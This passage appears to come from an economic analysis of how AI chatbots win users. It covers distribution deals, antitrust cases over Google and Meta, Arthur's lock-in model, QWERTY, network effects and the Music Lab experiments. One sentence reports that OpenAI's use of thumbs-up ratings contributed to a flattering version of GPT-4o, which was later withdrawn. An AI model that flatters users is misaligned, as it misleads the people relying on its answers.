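Users of Google's search engine are harder to classify. AI Mode, which answers a search with a conversation, has over a billion monthly users. AI Overviews puts a generated summary above the ordinary results, so people can read one without having wanted a chatbot. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google is merging both features with ordinary search. Once they are merged, about as many people will use Google's AI as use Google, and that number will be little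 evidence of whether they like the model. Pichai says that searches are growing faster than at any time in five years and credits the AI features. That growth is some evidence that people find the features useful, though follow-up questions also raise the count.

Figures for office software have a similar weakness. Google reports that nearly 90% of the hundred largest US companies use Gemini Enterprise, its product for businesses. A company may count as a customer when only one department uses it, so this figure is evidence of reach and perhaps trial use.

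### Copilot as a test case

Microsoft's Copilot had better placement than almost any other assistant. It comes installed on Windows 11, and Microsoft has added it to Outlook, Word and Excel. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes those programs, had 470 million paid seats in October 2026. If placement decided adoption, Copilot should be one of the most used chatbots.

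| Measure | Copilot | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Paid Microsoft 365 seats | 450 million | January 2026 |
| Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot | 15 million | January 2026 |
| Monthly users of all Copilot products | 100 million | last total published by January 2026 |
| Share of chatbot use on the web | about 1% | early 2026 |
| Share of office workers' tracked AI time | about 1% | January to April 2026 |

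The first three figures appear in Jacobs (2026), *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off*. Only about 3% of Microsoft 365 seats had the paid version of Copilot, which costs extra, so that figure reflects its price as well as its appeal. The web share comes from Windows Latest's *Microsoft says MS 365 Copilot is now a daily habit* (2026). The last row comes from DeskTime, a company that tracks how office workers use their computers. TechRadar's *Could ChatGPT suffer Firefox's fate?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 74.7% of the same AI time, Gemini 14.4% and Claude 8.6%.

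Both 1% figures probably understate Copilot use. Web counts leave out the Windows app, and tracking software may count Copilot use inside Word as Word use. But other evidence also suggests weak continued use. Futurism's *Microsoft's AI Efforts Are Faceplanting* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some companies use only about 10% of the Copilot seats they pay for.

The same report cites a survey of more than 150,000 US customers by the research firm Recon Analytics. The share who named Copilot as their main chatbot fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 12.8% to 15.7%. Copilot lost ground whether its figure covers only its own paying customers, as Futurism says, or everyone who pays for a chatbot, which would fit the comparison with Gemini better.

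Microsoft's own figures, however, show Copilot growing. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI success is more about getting intense users* reports more than 20 million paying users of Microsoft 365 Copilot in April 2026, up from 15 million in January. Nadella said that people used it weekly as much as Outlook, presumably meaning that those who had it opened it about as often. In October he announced that daily users had grown by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. Growth rates are hard to interpret without totals, since a fivefold rise can still leave a small number of users. But they do contradict the idea that Copilot's placement has produced nothing.

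Employers often choose AI tools for their staff. *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* (Webster, 2026) finds that Copilot leads among the tools US employers assign, but that the order changes when workers choose for themselves. In December 2025 Blind, an app where verified employees post anonymously, asked 1,215 tech workers which AI model they used most. In the results reproduced by SoylentNews, 34% of respondents at Microsoft named Claude and 32% Copilot. The gap is too small to mean much in a survey of this size, but one would expect Microsoft's own staff to favour Copilot heavily. Most respondents were software engineers, who compare tools more than most office workers do.

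Under the copying test, most of the gap between Copilot and ChatGPT must come from outside the model, because Copilot has run mainly on OpenAI's models for most of its history and the two assistants had closely related weights. Customers complained about confusing versions of Copilot, about having it forced on them, and about assistants that didn't work together. ChatGPT also had the stronger brand and years of its users' habits. Since other extrinsic factors outweighed placement, Copilot's weakness isn't evidence that better models beat better distribution, and it doesn't raise S.

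Providing an assistant at work can still lead people to adopt it. PYMNTS's *Captive at Work, Adopted at Home*, based on a 2026 survey of US consumers, reports that 78% of workers whose employer provides or requires an AI tool also use it for personal tasks. The figure falls to 44% for personal tasks outside working hours, when people can more easily use something else. PYMNTS's *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can't Work Without* (2026) finds that exposure at work raises the use of Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, while ChatGPT's popularity seems largely independent of it. This fits the search experiment, where trial helped the less familiar product. But neither survey assigned tools at random, and some employers may have bought what their staff already liked.

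### Meta AI and the rivals on WhatsApp

Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, and by October 2025 it had more than a billion monthly users. More than three billion people use at least one of these apps every day, so fewer than a third of them used the assistant in a month despite its very prominent placement. Some of those who did may only have wanted to search their messages, because Meta AI shares WhatsApp's search bar. In Blind's survey, only 8% of respondents at Meta named Meta AI as the model they used most, while 50% named Claude.

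Until January 2026, people could also use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia inside WhatsApp. They connected through a tool that Meta sells to businesses for talking to customers. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose assistants from the tool from 15 January, leaving only its own assistant on WhatsApp. OpenAI said that 50 million people used ChatGPT through WhatsApp (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law*), about 6% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. A small company without a well-known app could lose most of its users to such a ban.

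Italy's competition authority had already opened a case in July 2025 over the way Meta placed Meta AI in WhatsApp. In December it ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival assistants in Italy while the investigation continued. Brazil's authority opened its own case, and by February 2026 exemptions let people in both countries keep using rival assistants.

The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened its investigation in December 2025. Meta let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp in March 2026 for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee had much the same effect as the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta said it would appeal. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta risks fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if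 it doesn't comply.

Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains the legal reasoning. The Commission considers that Meta has dominated the European market for messaging apps since at least January 2023. It also relies on Meta having withdrawn access it had already granted. To force a company to open a product for the first time, a regulator generally has to show that rivals can't do without it. The standard is lower when the company had already opened the product and then closed it.

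In its full decision, published in October 2026, the European Commission rejected Meta's argument that WhatsApp is not a key channel for chatbots (summarised in MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The decision is provisional, and it finds a risk of harm but doesn't measure how many users rivals lost.

The ban created a useful natural experiment. In early 2026 people in Italy could still use rival assistants on WhatsApp, while people in Spain could not, and the models were the same in both countries. If use of Meta AI rose faster in Spain than in Italy after 15 January, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much the exclusion helped Meta. If people in Spain opened the ChatGPT app instead, Meta's argument would look stronger.

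### The US case against Google

In 2024 a US court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. Allcott and colleagues cite a figure of $26 billion a year for these payments. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for placement, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

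He also applied the limits to generative AI, so that Google could not use the same methods to win the next market. Google may not make phone makers install the Gemini app to get access to its app store, or stop a partner from also distributing a rival's AI product. A later order limited default deals to one year, which should make placement follow quality more closely because partners have to reconsider their choice every year. The ruling lets Google put Gemini in its own search engine, which is probably Gemini's most valuable placement.

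The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by May Google had not yet had to hand over any data because a technical committee was still working out the terms. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reports that Google has appealed, arguing that Apple chose its search engine on merit and that no evidence shows customers would have picked a rival without the contracts. Google also wants to keep AI companies such as OpenAI from receiving its data, even if the rest of the ruling stands.

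The government and the states have also appealed, because they consider the remedies too weak. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". In October 2026 the US Department of Justice and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December.

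The search experiment partly supports both explanations. Almost all Google users who had to choose a search engine chose Google, which supports Google's claim that it succeeds on merit. But a third of those paid to switch to Bing chose to keep it, and the default contracts are one reason so few people try it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click only from 23.5% to 24.8%, although they call this part of their work speculative. Each extra search improves a search engine less than the one before, so an AI company that starts with little search data might gain more from Google's data than Bing would.

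### Models that win their placement

Sometimes a model gets its placement because it is good. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's own models, including those behind Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant. Apple said that it had evaluated the options and found Google's technology the most capable. It chose Google even though Siri could already pass questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

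Who pays whom is a useful clue in such deals. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine, whereas press reports said Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year for Gemini. A company that pays for a model has good reason to pick the best one for the money, while a company that receives payment may accept a slightly worse product.

Apple probably chose Gemini for Siri for reasons besides quality. Press reports said that Apple had considered Anthropic's Claude and that Anthropic wanted much more money. Google and Apple already had a profitable relationship through search. The deal brings Gemini a very large audience, but Siri's users may not know which model they are using, so it does little for Gemini's brand. It may do more for models derived from Gemini, since Apple builds its own models from it.

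Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and had built Copilot around OpenAI's models, yet by early 2026 Copilot's research assistant could also run on Claude, a rival's model. Because Microsoft had a financial reason to favour OpenAI, its decision to add Claude is fairly good evidence that Claude's abilities mattered, though Microsoft may also have wanted to depend less on one supplier.

Employers' choices of AI model probably both shape and reflect what their staff prefer. A software company may buy Claude because its programmers asked for it, and those programmers would have used Claude at home anyway. Survey results would then make it look as if using Claude at work led them to use it at home. Mergers offer a way to separate the two effects. When a company buys a smaller one and moves the acquired staff onto the assistant it already uses, their preferences have little to do with the change.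 If they start using the new assistant at home, and keep using it after they leave the company, the workplace placement probably caused it.

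## Network effects and increasing returns

Distribution deals such as phone contracts and office bundles bring users to a product. Under increasing returns, a product's existing users also make it more attractive to the next person, so an early lead can grow without further deals. Network effects are increasing returns that come from other users. They can be direct, as when each new telephone owner gives the others one more person to call, or indirect, as when a popular phone attracts more apps. Increasing returns can also arise when the maker uses the experience, data or money it gains from many customers to improve the product.

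### Arthur's model

The economist Brian Arthur imagines an island where cars have just arrived and people may drive on either side of the road. Drivers have no preference at first, but once one side is well ahead, nobody wants to use the other. A chance event such as a dog running into the road could settle which side wins. Arthur turned this idea into a simple mathematical model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), later published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

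The model has two technologies, A and B, and two types of adopter in equal numbers. Type 1 prefers A and type 2 prefers B. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Each picks whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it for good. The payoff is a fixed amount, which reflects the adopter's taste, plus r for every earlier adopter of the same technology.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
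|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (prefers A) | a₁ + r·n_A | b₁ + r·n_B |
| Type 2 (prefers B) | a₂ + r·n_A | b₂ + r·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of adopters who have already chosen A and B. Arthur lets r differ between the types, but a single value keeps the arithmetic simple. Type 1 adopters choose B against their own taste when b₁ + r·n_B exceeds a₁ + r·n_A, that is, when B's lead is greater than (a₁ − b₁)/r. Type 2 adopters choose A against theirs when A's lead is greater than (b₂ − a₂)/r.

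Suppose r is 0.1 and each type values its favourite at 2 more than the alternative. Both thresholds are then 2/0.1 = 20. Until one technology leads by 20, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like the running score in a series of coin tosses. Once A leads by 20, type 2 adopters choose it too, so its lead can only grow, which Arthur calls lock-in.

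Let p(d) be the chance that A wins when its lead is d. The next arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one, so p(d) = ½p(d + 1) + ½p(d − 1). Each value is the average of its two neighbours, so p rises in a straight line from 0 at d = −20, where B has locked in, to 1 at d = +20, where A has locked in. At the start, where d = 0, A's chance of winning is one half.

If A becomes better by 0.5 for everyone, type 1 adopters prefer it by 2.5, so B needs a lead of 25 to win them over. Type 2 adopters prefer B by only 1.5, so A needs a lead of 15. A's chance of winning is the distance to B's threshold divided by the distance between the thresholds, or 25/40 = 62.5%. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

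| Quality gap in A's favour | Lead A needs | Lead B needs | Chance that A wins | Average adopters before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 400 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 62.5% | 375 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 75% | 300 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 35 | 87.5% | 175 |

These figures assume that an adopter who finds the two technologies equal joins the leader. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement, sets each threshold one adopter further out, which changes 62.5% to 61.9% (26/42).

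A's chance of winning is ½ + q/(2g), where q is the quality gap and g is the taste gap. Weaker returns (a smaller r) delay lock-in but don't change this chance. If r were 0.01, the thresholds in the first row would be 200, and lock-in would take 40,000 adopters on average.

### Why S is low but not zero

Suppose there are many separate markets like this one, in each of which one technology is better by 0.5. If a technology scores 1 for winning its market and 0 for losing, the better technologies average 0.625 and the worse ones 0.375. The scores have a variance of 0.25, of which quality accounts for 0.125², or about 6%. The other 94% comes from the order in which adopters happened to arrive, which is extrinsic because a different order could have reversed the result for the same two technologies. In general, quality explains a share of (q/g)², which rises to 25% when the quality gap is 1.

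Increasing returns can also strengthen the effect of quality. If r were zero, type 1 adopters would always choose A and type 2 adopters would always choose B, so the market would split evenly and A would gain no share from being better by 0.5. With increasing returns, A's average share across many markets rises to 62.5%, but chance plays a large part in any single market. Observers of an industry with only one such market may never learn what the average would have been.

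Lock-in also makes the leader harder to displace as its lead grows. When A leads by 40 adopters, that lead is worth 4 to anyone who joins A. B would have to improve by more than 2 to win back type 2 adopters and by more than 6 to win type 1. When A leads by 100, those figures are 8 and 12. A small subsidy for B has no effect at that stage, which is why Arthur concludes that modest taxes or subsidies work only before lock-in.

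Someone who compares the two technologies late will probably overestimate S. If the return comes from improvements that makers learn through use, A really is better by 10 when it leads by 100, and a copy of A would have the same improvement, so A seems to have won on merit. Arthur gives petrol and steam cars as a possible example. One or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead between 1896 and 1898, manufacturers switched to petrol, and steam engines never received the same development. He cites engineering studies suggesting that a fully developed steam car might have been preferable, though he advises caution about such claims. As with Bourrat's chatbots, whose early publicity funded better successors, the estimate of S depends on the period one chooses.

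The model makes the strong assumptions that adopters choose once and never look ahead, that nobody owns or prices the technologies, and that returns to adoption grow without limit. Arthur notes that if returns level off, both technologies can survive. In the example, if earlier adoption could add at most 1.5 to either payoff, it could not outweigh a taste gap of 2, and neither type would ever switch.

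### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous real example of lock-in is the layout of the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how the printer Christopher Sholes spent about six years after 1867 rearranging the keys of a machine whose metal arms jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The gun maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. Sales were poor at first, and when the 1880s began, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals were by then introducing designs that avoided the jamming problem. Some used the Ideal keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that are enough to write over 70% of English words.

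Touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, changed the market because its inventors had adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers bought machines that typists could already use, so more typists learned that layout. Learning a new layout was expensive for typists, but manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well. The economic historian Paul David concludes that competition led the industry to standardise too early on the wrong system.

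That conclusion holds only if QWERTY is worse than the alternatives. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. *The Dvorak Keyboard* reports that in a 1944 Navy study, fourteen typists needed an average of 52 hours to match their old speed and ended up 74% faster. But the group was small, and the figures come from Dvorak, who had patented the layout. A fair test would also give the same hours of practice to typists who stayed with QWERTY, since they might improve too.

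Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign versions, such as AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to their users' problems. Hossain and Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory markets in 2009 and found no cases, according to Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). That result is only partly relevant to typewriters, because participants in a short experiment haven't spent months learning a skill that works with only one product.

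Even if QWERTY is as good as any other layout, its history is a plausible case of falling S. On David's account, the layout first survived because of one of its own traits, which was that it reduced jamming. By the 1890s newer machines no longer jammed, so that trait had stopped mattering, but the layout kept spreading because typists already knew it.

### Three degrees of path dependence

A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this is common but deny that it usually does any harm. In a later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

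- First-degree path dependence means that early events have lasting effects, but nobody is worse off. Two video formats might be equally good, for instance, and chance might pick one.
- Second-degree path dependence means that the outcome turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when they chose.
- Third-degree path dependence means that people end up with a worse outcome although someone knew, or could have known, of a feasible way to get a better one.

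Only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it requires unlikely conditions. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster and overtakes A's after 30 adopters. Arthur expects everyone to choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that people who know the payoffs and expect a large market will choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, choosing A is not an avoidable mistake. If only a few people know them, they can buy the rights to B, subsidise its early adopters and recover the cost from later ones. The owner of the technology that will be worth more can afford the larger subsidy.

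The argument from ownership applies better to AI models than to keyboards, because no one owned the whole system of typewriters, typists and typing schools. AI models have owners, and some of them subsidise early use, as xAI did when it gave away its coding model in some apps. But a rich company with a weaker model can also pay for early adopters, so a subsidy is not a reliable sign of quality.

This dispute is mostly about whether markets make avoidable mistakes, which is a different question from whether S is high. If two chatbots are equally good and one wins by chance, users lose nothing, but the winner's traits did not decide its success. Liebowitz and Margolis could therefore be right about efficiency in a market where S is close to zero.

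In their own main example, however, a trait that customers wanted outweighed an early lead. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its cassette was the size of a paperback and originally held one hour of recording. The rival VHS format used larger cassettes that held more tape. RCA's VHS machine, which went on sale in summer 1977, could record for four hours, compared with two for Sony's. Within months, VHS was outselling Betamax. IIASA and others still call Betamax the better technology, but Liebowitz and Margolis found little difference apart from cassette size and playing time.

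### Quality and network effects in software

Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009), in *Does Quality Win*, compared the influence of quality and an early lead in 19 markets for personal computer products during the 1980s and 1990s, including word processors, web browsers and microprocessors. They chose these markets because network effects were supposed to be strong there. To measure quality, they had two raters turn magazine reviews into scores. They measured a product's network by its market share over the previous three years, roughly the time people kept a program before replacing it.

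The leading product held its position for only 3.8 years on average. Tellis and colleagues found 34 cases in which one product overtook another in market share. In 30 of them, the product that moved ahead had overtaken its rival in quality that year or earlier, or had been better all along. Microsoft's spreadsheet Excel, for example, passed Lotus in quality in 1989 and in market share in 1993. In personal finance, Microsoft had the stronger brand and distribution, but Microsoft Money never caught up with Quicken, which reviewers rated higher.

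Quality and recent market share both mattered in the statistical analysis. In one version, a one-point rise on the quality scale, which ran from 2 to 10, was associated with a gain of about 4 percentage points in market share, while a 10-point gain in recent share was associated with less than one further point. Earlier quality helped predict later market share, but earlier share did not predict later quality ratings. This makes it less likely that reviewers simply praised whatever was selling.

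The study also found that network effects strengthened the effect of quality. Tellis and colleagues explain this by supposing that some buyers compare products while others use whatever their coworkers use. The second group then benefits from the judgement of the first.

The study's main weakness is missing data on distribution. Tellis and colleagues had no good figures for advertising or retailer support, and they did not account for bundling. Microsoft's Internet Explorer overtook Netscape in market share about a year after overtaking it in quality. The timing suggests that quality mattered, but Microsoft also supplied Explorer with Windows, and the study can't separate the two causes. The same problem affects Word and Excel, which Microsoft sold together in an office package. When better products also get better distribution, their traits look more important than they are (see the section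 on measuring S).

In *Quality May Not Win*, a commentary on the study, Ratchford (2009) finds the evidence compelling for software, where better products generally won after a short delay. In *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, Gretz and Basuroy (2013) repeated the analysis for American video games between 1995 and 2007. Quality and network effects both influenced market share here too, but their strength varied over the life of each generation of products.

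ChatGPT has led the chatbot market for almost four years, which is about the average for the leaders Tellis and colleagues studied. So the length of its lead is not yet evidence of lock-in. Stronger evidence would be a rival that was clearly better for several years and still failed to overtake it.

### Learning from users' data

The best-known argument for increasing returns in AI is that a popular model gets more feedback from its users, who rate answers, correct mistakes and ask again when a reply is unhelpful. If developers can use this feedback to improve the model, it should get better faster than its rivals and attract even more users.

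Cursor, a code editor, offers a fairly direct example of how use can improve a model. Its autocomplete model suggests an edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In September 2025 Cursor reported that it was continually retraining the model on these reactions. It said a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These are a company's claims about its own product, but the mechanism is plausible because an accepted edit is usually one the programmer wanted. The data went to the editor's maker, which also offers customers large models from several other companies.

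Ratings of chatbot answers are a less reliable signal. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings contributed to the flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. Allcott and colleagues also expected Bing to gain only a little from Google's data, which suggests that extra data helps less as a company accumulates more.

ChatGPT did not pull away from its rivals in 2025 despite having far more visitors, which suggests that ordinary conversations don't give a large advantage. In May, its website had more than 50 times as many visits as Claude's. Yet programmers on OpenRouter were spending most of their money on Claude, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had recently taken first place on several benchmarks. Total users may be the wrong measure, however, since Anthropic could have been learning more from a small number of programmers than OpenAI did from millions of people asking everyday questions.

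Privacy terms limit this kind of learning. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on what business customers send through their developer services, so they don't learn from some of the most useful data. Consumer data is easier to obtain. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumer users to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, which suggests it expected the data to be valuable.

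Rivals can also acquire some of what a leading model has learned by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also released six smaller models made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the rivals' models improved.

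If distillation let rivals absorb 80% of what the leader learns from its users, the benefit of being one adopter ahead in Arthur's model would fall from 0.1 to 0.02. In the example with equal quality, the lead needed for lock-in would rise from 20 adopters to 100, and the average number of adopters before lock-in would rise from 400 to 10,000. Distillation would therefore give a rival much more time to release something better. It would also weaken the link between a model's popularity and its quality, because the rival would improve without having the leader's users.

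### Tools, integrations and app stores

Developers write software around popular models, which can make those models more useful. A company may prefer a model that already connects to its calendar, database and code editor. This is an indirect network effect, like the one between typewriters and typists.

The typewriter history also shows why such an effect may not protect a particular company. Once typists knew QWERTY, rival manufacturers copied the layout, so the market was locked in to the keyboard but not to Remington. Similarly, OpenAI's early popularity led many programmers to write software for its interface, the format in which a program sends a request to a model and receives an answer. Google, DeepSeek and many smaller companies now accept requests in that format, so a developer can often switch to their models by changing only the address and the model name in the program.

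Connections to other software have followed the same pattern. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support soon afterwards. In December 2025 Anthropic handed control to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects. Someone who builds a connection to a company's customer database can now use it with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each new connection makes AI models in general more useful but gives little advantage to the one with the most users.

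Routers, which are software that sends each request to one of several models, sometimes based on price or speed, reduce lock-in further. Adopters in Arthur's model choose once and keep the technology, but an app using a router can choose again with every request. The leading model on OpenRouter changed rapidly in 2025, as one would expect when apps can switch this easily.

Even with a common interface, models behave differently, so developers still have to retest their instructions when they switch. Companies can also withdraw access to their models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that it gave Windsurf, a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Programmers who use a tool made by the model's own developer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, avoid that risk, and the developer can train the model to work well with the tool. If programmers come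 to prefer these combinations, integrations could again favour particular companies.

Chatbot app stores are the closest parallel to the network effects that helped phone makers. OpenAI opened a store for customised versions of ChatGPT in January 2024, and in October 2025 it let outside companies, including Spotify, Canva and Zillow, offer apps within conversations. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by then, which gave companies a strong reason to take part, and a wide choice of apps might attract more users. But OpenAI based its tools for building these apps on the Model Context Protocol, so developers can reuse some of their work elsewhere. ChatGPT's share of visits to the main chatbot websites fell sharply in the six months after the apps launched. Too much else changed in that time to measure the effect of the apps, but a strong network effect should have raised ChatGPT's share.

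### Revenue and computing power

A successful developer can spend its revenue on computing power, train a better model with it and win more customers. This cycle may be the strongest increasing return in AI, because training a leading model is expensive and a company can't raise the money by copying a rival's interface. The cycle fits Hendrycks's remark that suppliers keep improving the products that sell well.

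Evidence from OpenRouter suggests that revenue's effect on model improvement is weaker than it sounds. The token shares and prices that Nagle and Yue reported imply that closed models received about 96% of the spending. Yet open models kept catching up within months, and by 2026 they handled most of the tokens that Tunguz could classify. If revenue were the main source of improvement, the closed models' lead should have grown steadily.

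Money for computing power often comes from somewhere other than the model's own customers. Google can pay for Gemini with its advertising income, and Alibaba can pay for Qwen with income from online shopping and cloud services. Investors also finance companies that they expect to grow. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion, when Claude had only about 2% of visits to the main chatbot websites. Claude's popularity with business customers probably helped, but investors were also paying for the adoption they expected. The money that such expectations attract can produce the success that investors expected. Arthur makes a similar argument about buyers, who may choose a technology because they think others will.

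Rising efficiency has cut the cost of a given level of ability so fast that a smaller developer that can't afford to train the best new model can still sell one as capable as the leading models of a year or two earlier. That may be enough for translation or sorting customer complaints. Having revenue to spend on training should therefore matter most in separating the few companies that can pay for the largest training runs from everyone else. It explains less of the difference between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which can raise very large sums.

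### The cost of serving more users

A model can become cheaper to run per request as more people use it. A chip can process many requests at once, so a company with steady traffic wastes less of its capacity than one whose chips sit idle between requests. Large companies may also get better prices for chips and electricity, and they can spread the cost of their engineers over more customers.

These savings do not seem large enough for one supplier to drive out the rest. Many companies sell access to the same open models on OpenRouter, and if the biggest host had much lower costs, the others would have lost their customers or left. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the cheapest hosts charged less for a Qwen model than its own maker, which had run it the longest. A company probably gets most of the savings once it has enough requests to keep its machines busy.

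Serving more users can also make a product worse for the next one. Arthur uses hydroelectric power as an example of diminishing returns, because each new dam has to use a less suitable site. AI companies face shortages of chips. In March 2025, demand for ChatGPT's new image generator was so high that OpenAI temporarily limited its use. That August, Anthropic introduced weekly limits for paying Claude users after heavy use of its coding tool. Under diminishing returns, Arthur's barriers have the opposite effect, so when one technology gets too far ahead, new adopters choose the other. This happens on a small scale when a programmer reaches a weekly limit on Claude and opens a rival's tool.

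### Has the chatbot market locked in?

In Arthur's model, every newcomer after lock-in chooses the leading technology, so its share of all adopters climbs towards 100%. The chatbot market has not developed that way. ChatGPT's weekly users were still growing in autumn 2026, but rivals were also attracting newcomers, and their websites accounted for all the growth in visits over the previous year.

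This pattern fits increasing returns that level off, the case in which Arthur expects several technologies to survive. Stored history and habit are switching costs that could still keep existing users on ChatGPT. They don't make it more attractive to someone who has never used a chatbot, so they can preserve an early lead without increasing it.

Most of the returns also belong to a company or an app, and a model benefits only while it runs there. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, the new model gained the app's users, the company's revenue and the software that developers had connected to its interface. A copy of GPT-5 on another company's machines would have had none of these. It would still have had anything OpenAI learned about GPT-4o from its users and used in training GPT-5, because those lessons are in the weights.

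## Chance and popularity that feeds on itself

People sometimes choose a product because it is popular, even when other people's use doesn't make it any better. Someone may try a chatbot just because they read that a hundred million people use it. If enough people do this, a lucky start can grow into a large lead. This is a form of cumulative advantage, in which early success, whatever its cause, makes later success more likely. Researchers can't easily test this in a real market because they can't rerun its history.

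### The Music Lab experiments

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market many times. Their website offered free downloads of 48 songs by almost unknown bands. It drew 14,341 participants, mostly from another website popular with American teenagers.

Visitors saw a list of bands and songs, played any they chose, rated each song they played and could then download it. The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to a group that saw only the names. It divided the rest into eight "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first run, songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second,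 they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

A song's quality was measured by its share of downloads among visitors who saw no download counts. Here quality means appeal to visitors like these, which is also the kind of quality that matters for adoption.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares and close to 1 when one song has everything:

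G = Σ_i Σ_j |m_i − m_j| / (2S Σ_k m_k)

Here m_i is song i's share of downloads and S is the number of songs. Four songs with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% have a Gini coefficient of 0.25, and four with shares of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% have one of 0.55. A song's unpredictability is the average difference in its share across all pairs of worlds, and the overall measure is the average over all the songs. A song with 10% in one world, 4% in another and 1% in a third would score 6 percentage points.

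In both runs, success was more unequal in all eight worlds with visible counts than in the group without them, and it varied more from world to world. Both effects were larger in the second run. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues add that when people copy one another, success looks more predictable in hindsight, because everyone in the same world seems to agree on what is good.

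According to *Supporting Online Material for Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability* (2006), the median participant played one song and downloaded none, so what people happened to try first mattered a great deal. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that popularity affected which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. If chatbots work the same way, popularity affects which one people try, and the model's own traits influence whether they stay.

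### What happens to false popularity

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) reports a later experiment with false download counts, run on a similar website with 12,207 participants. Partway through, the researchers reversed the ranking in two worlds, so that the most popular song appeared last with the lowest count and the least popular appeared first with the highest. Many weak songs kept part of their false popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

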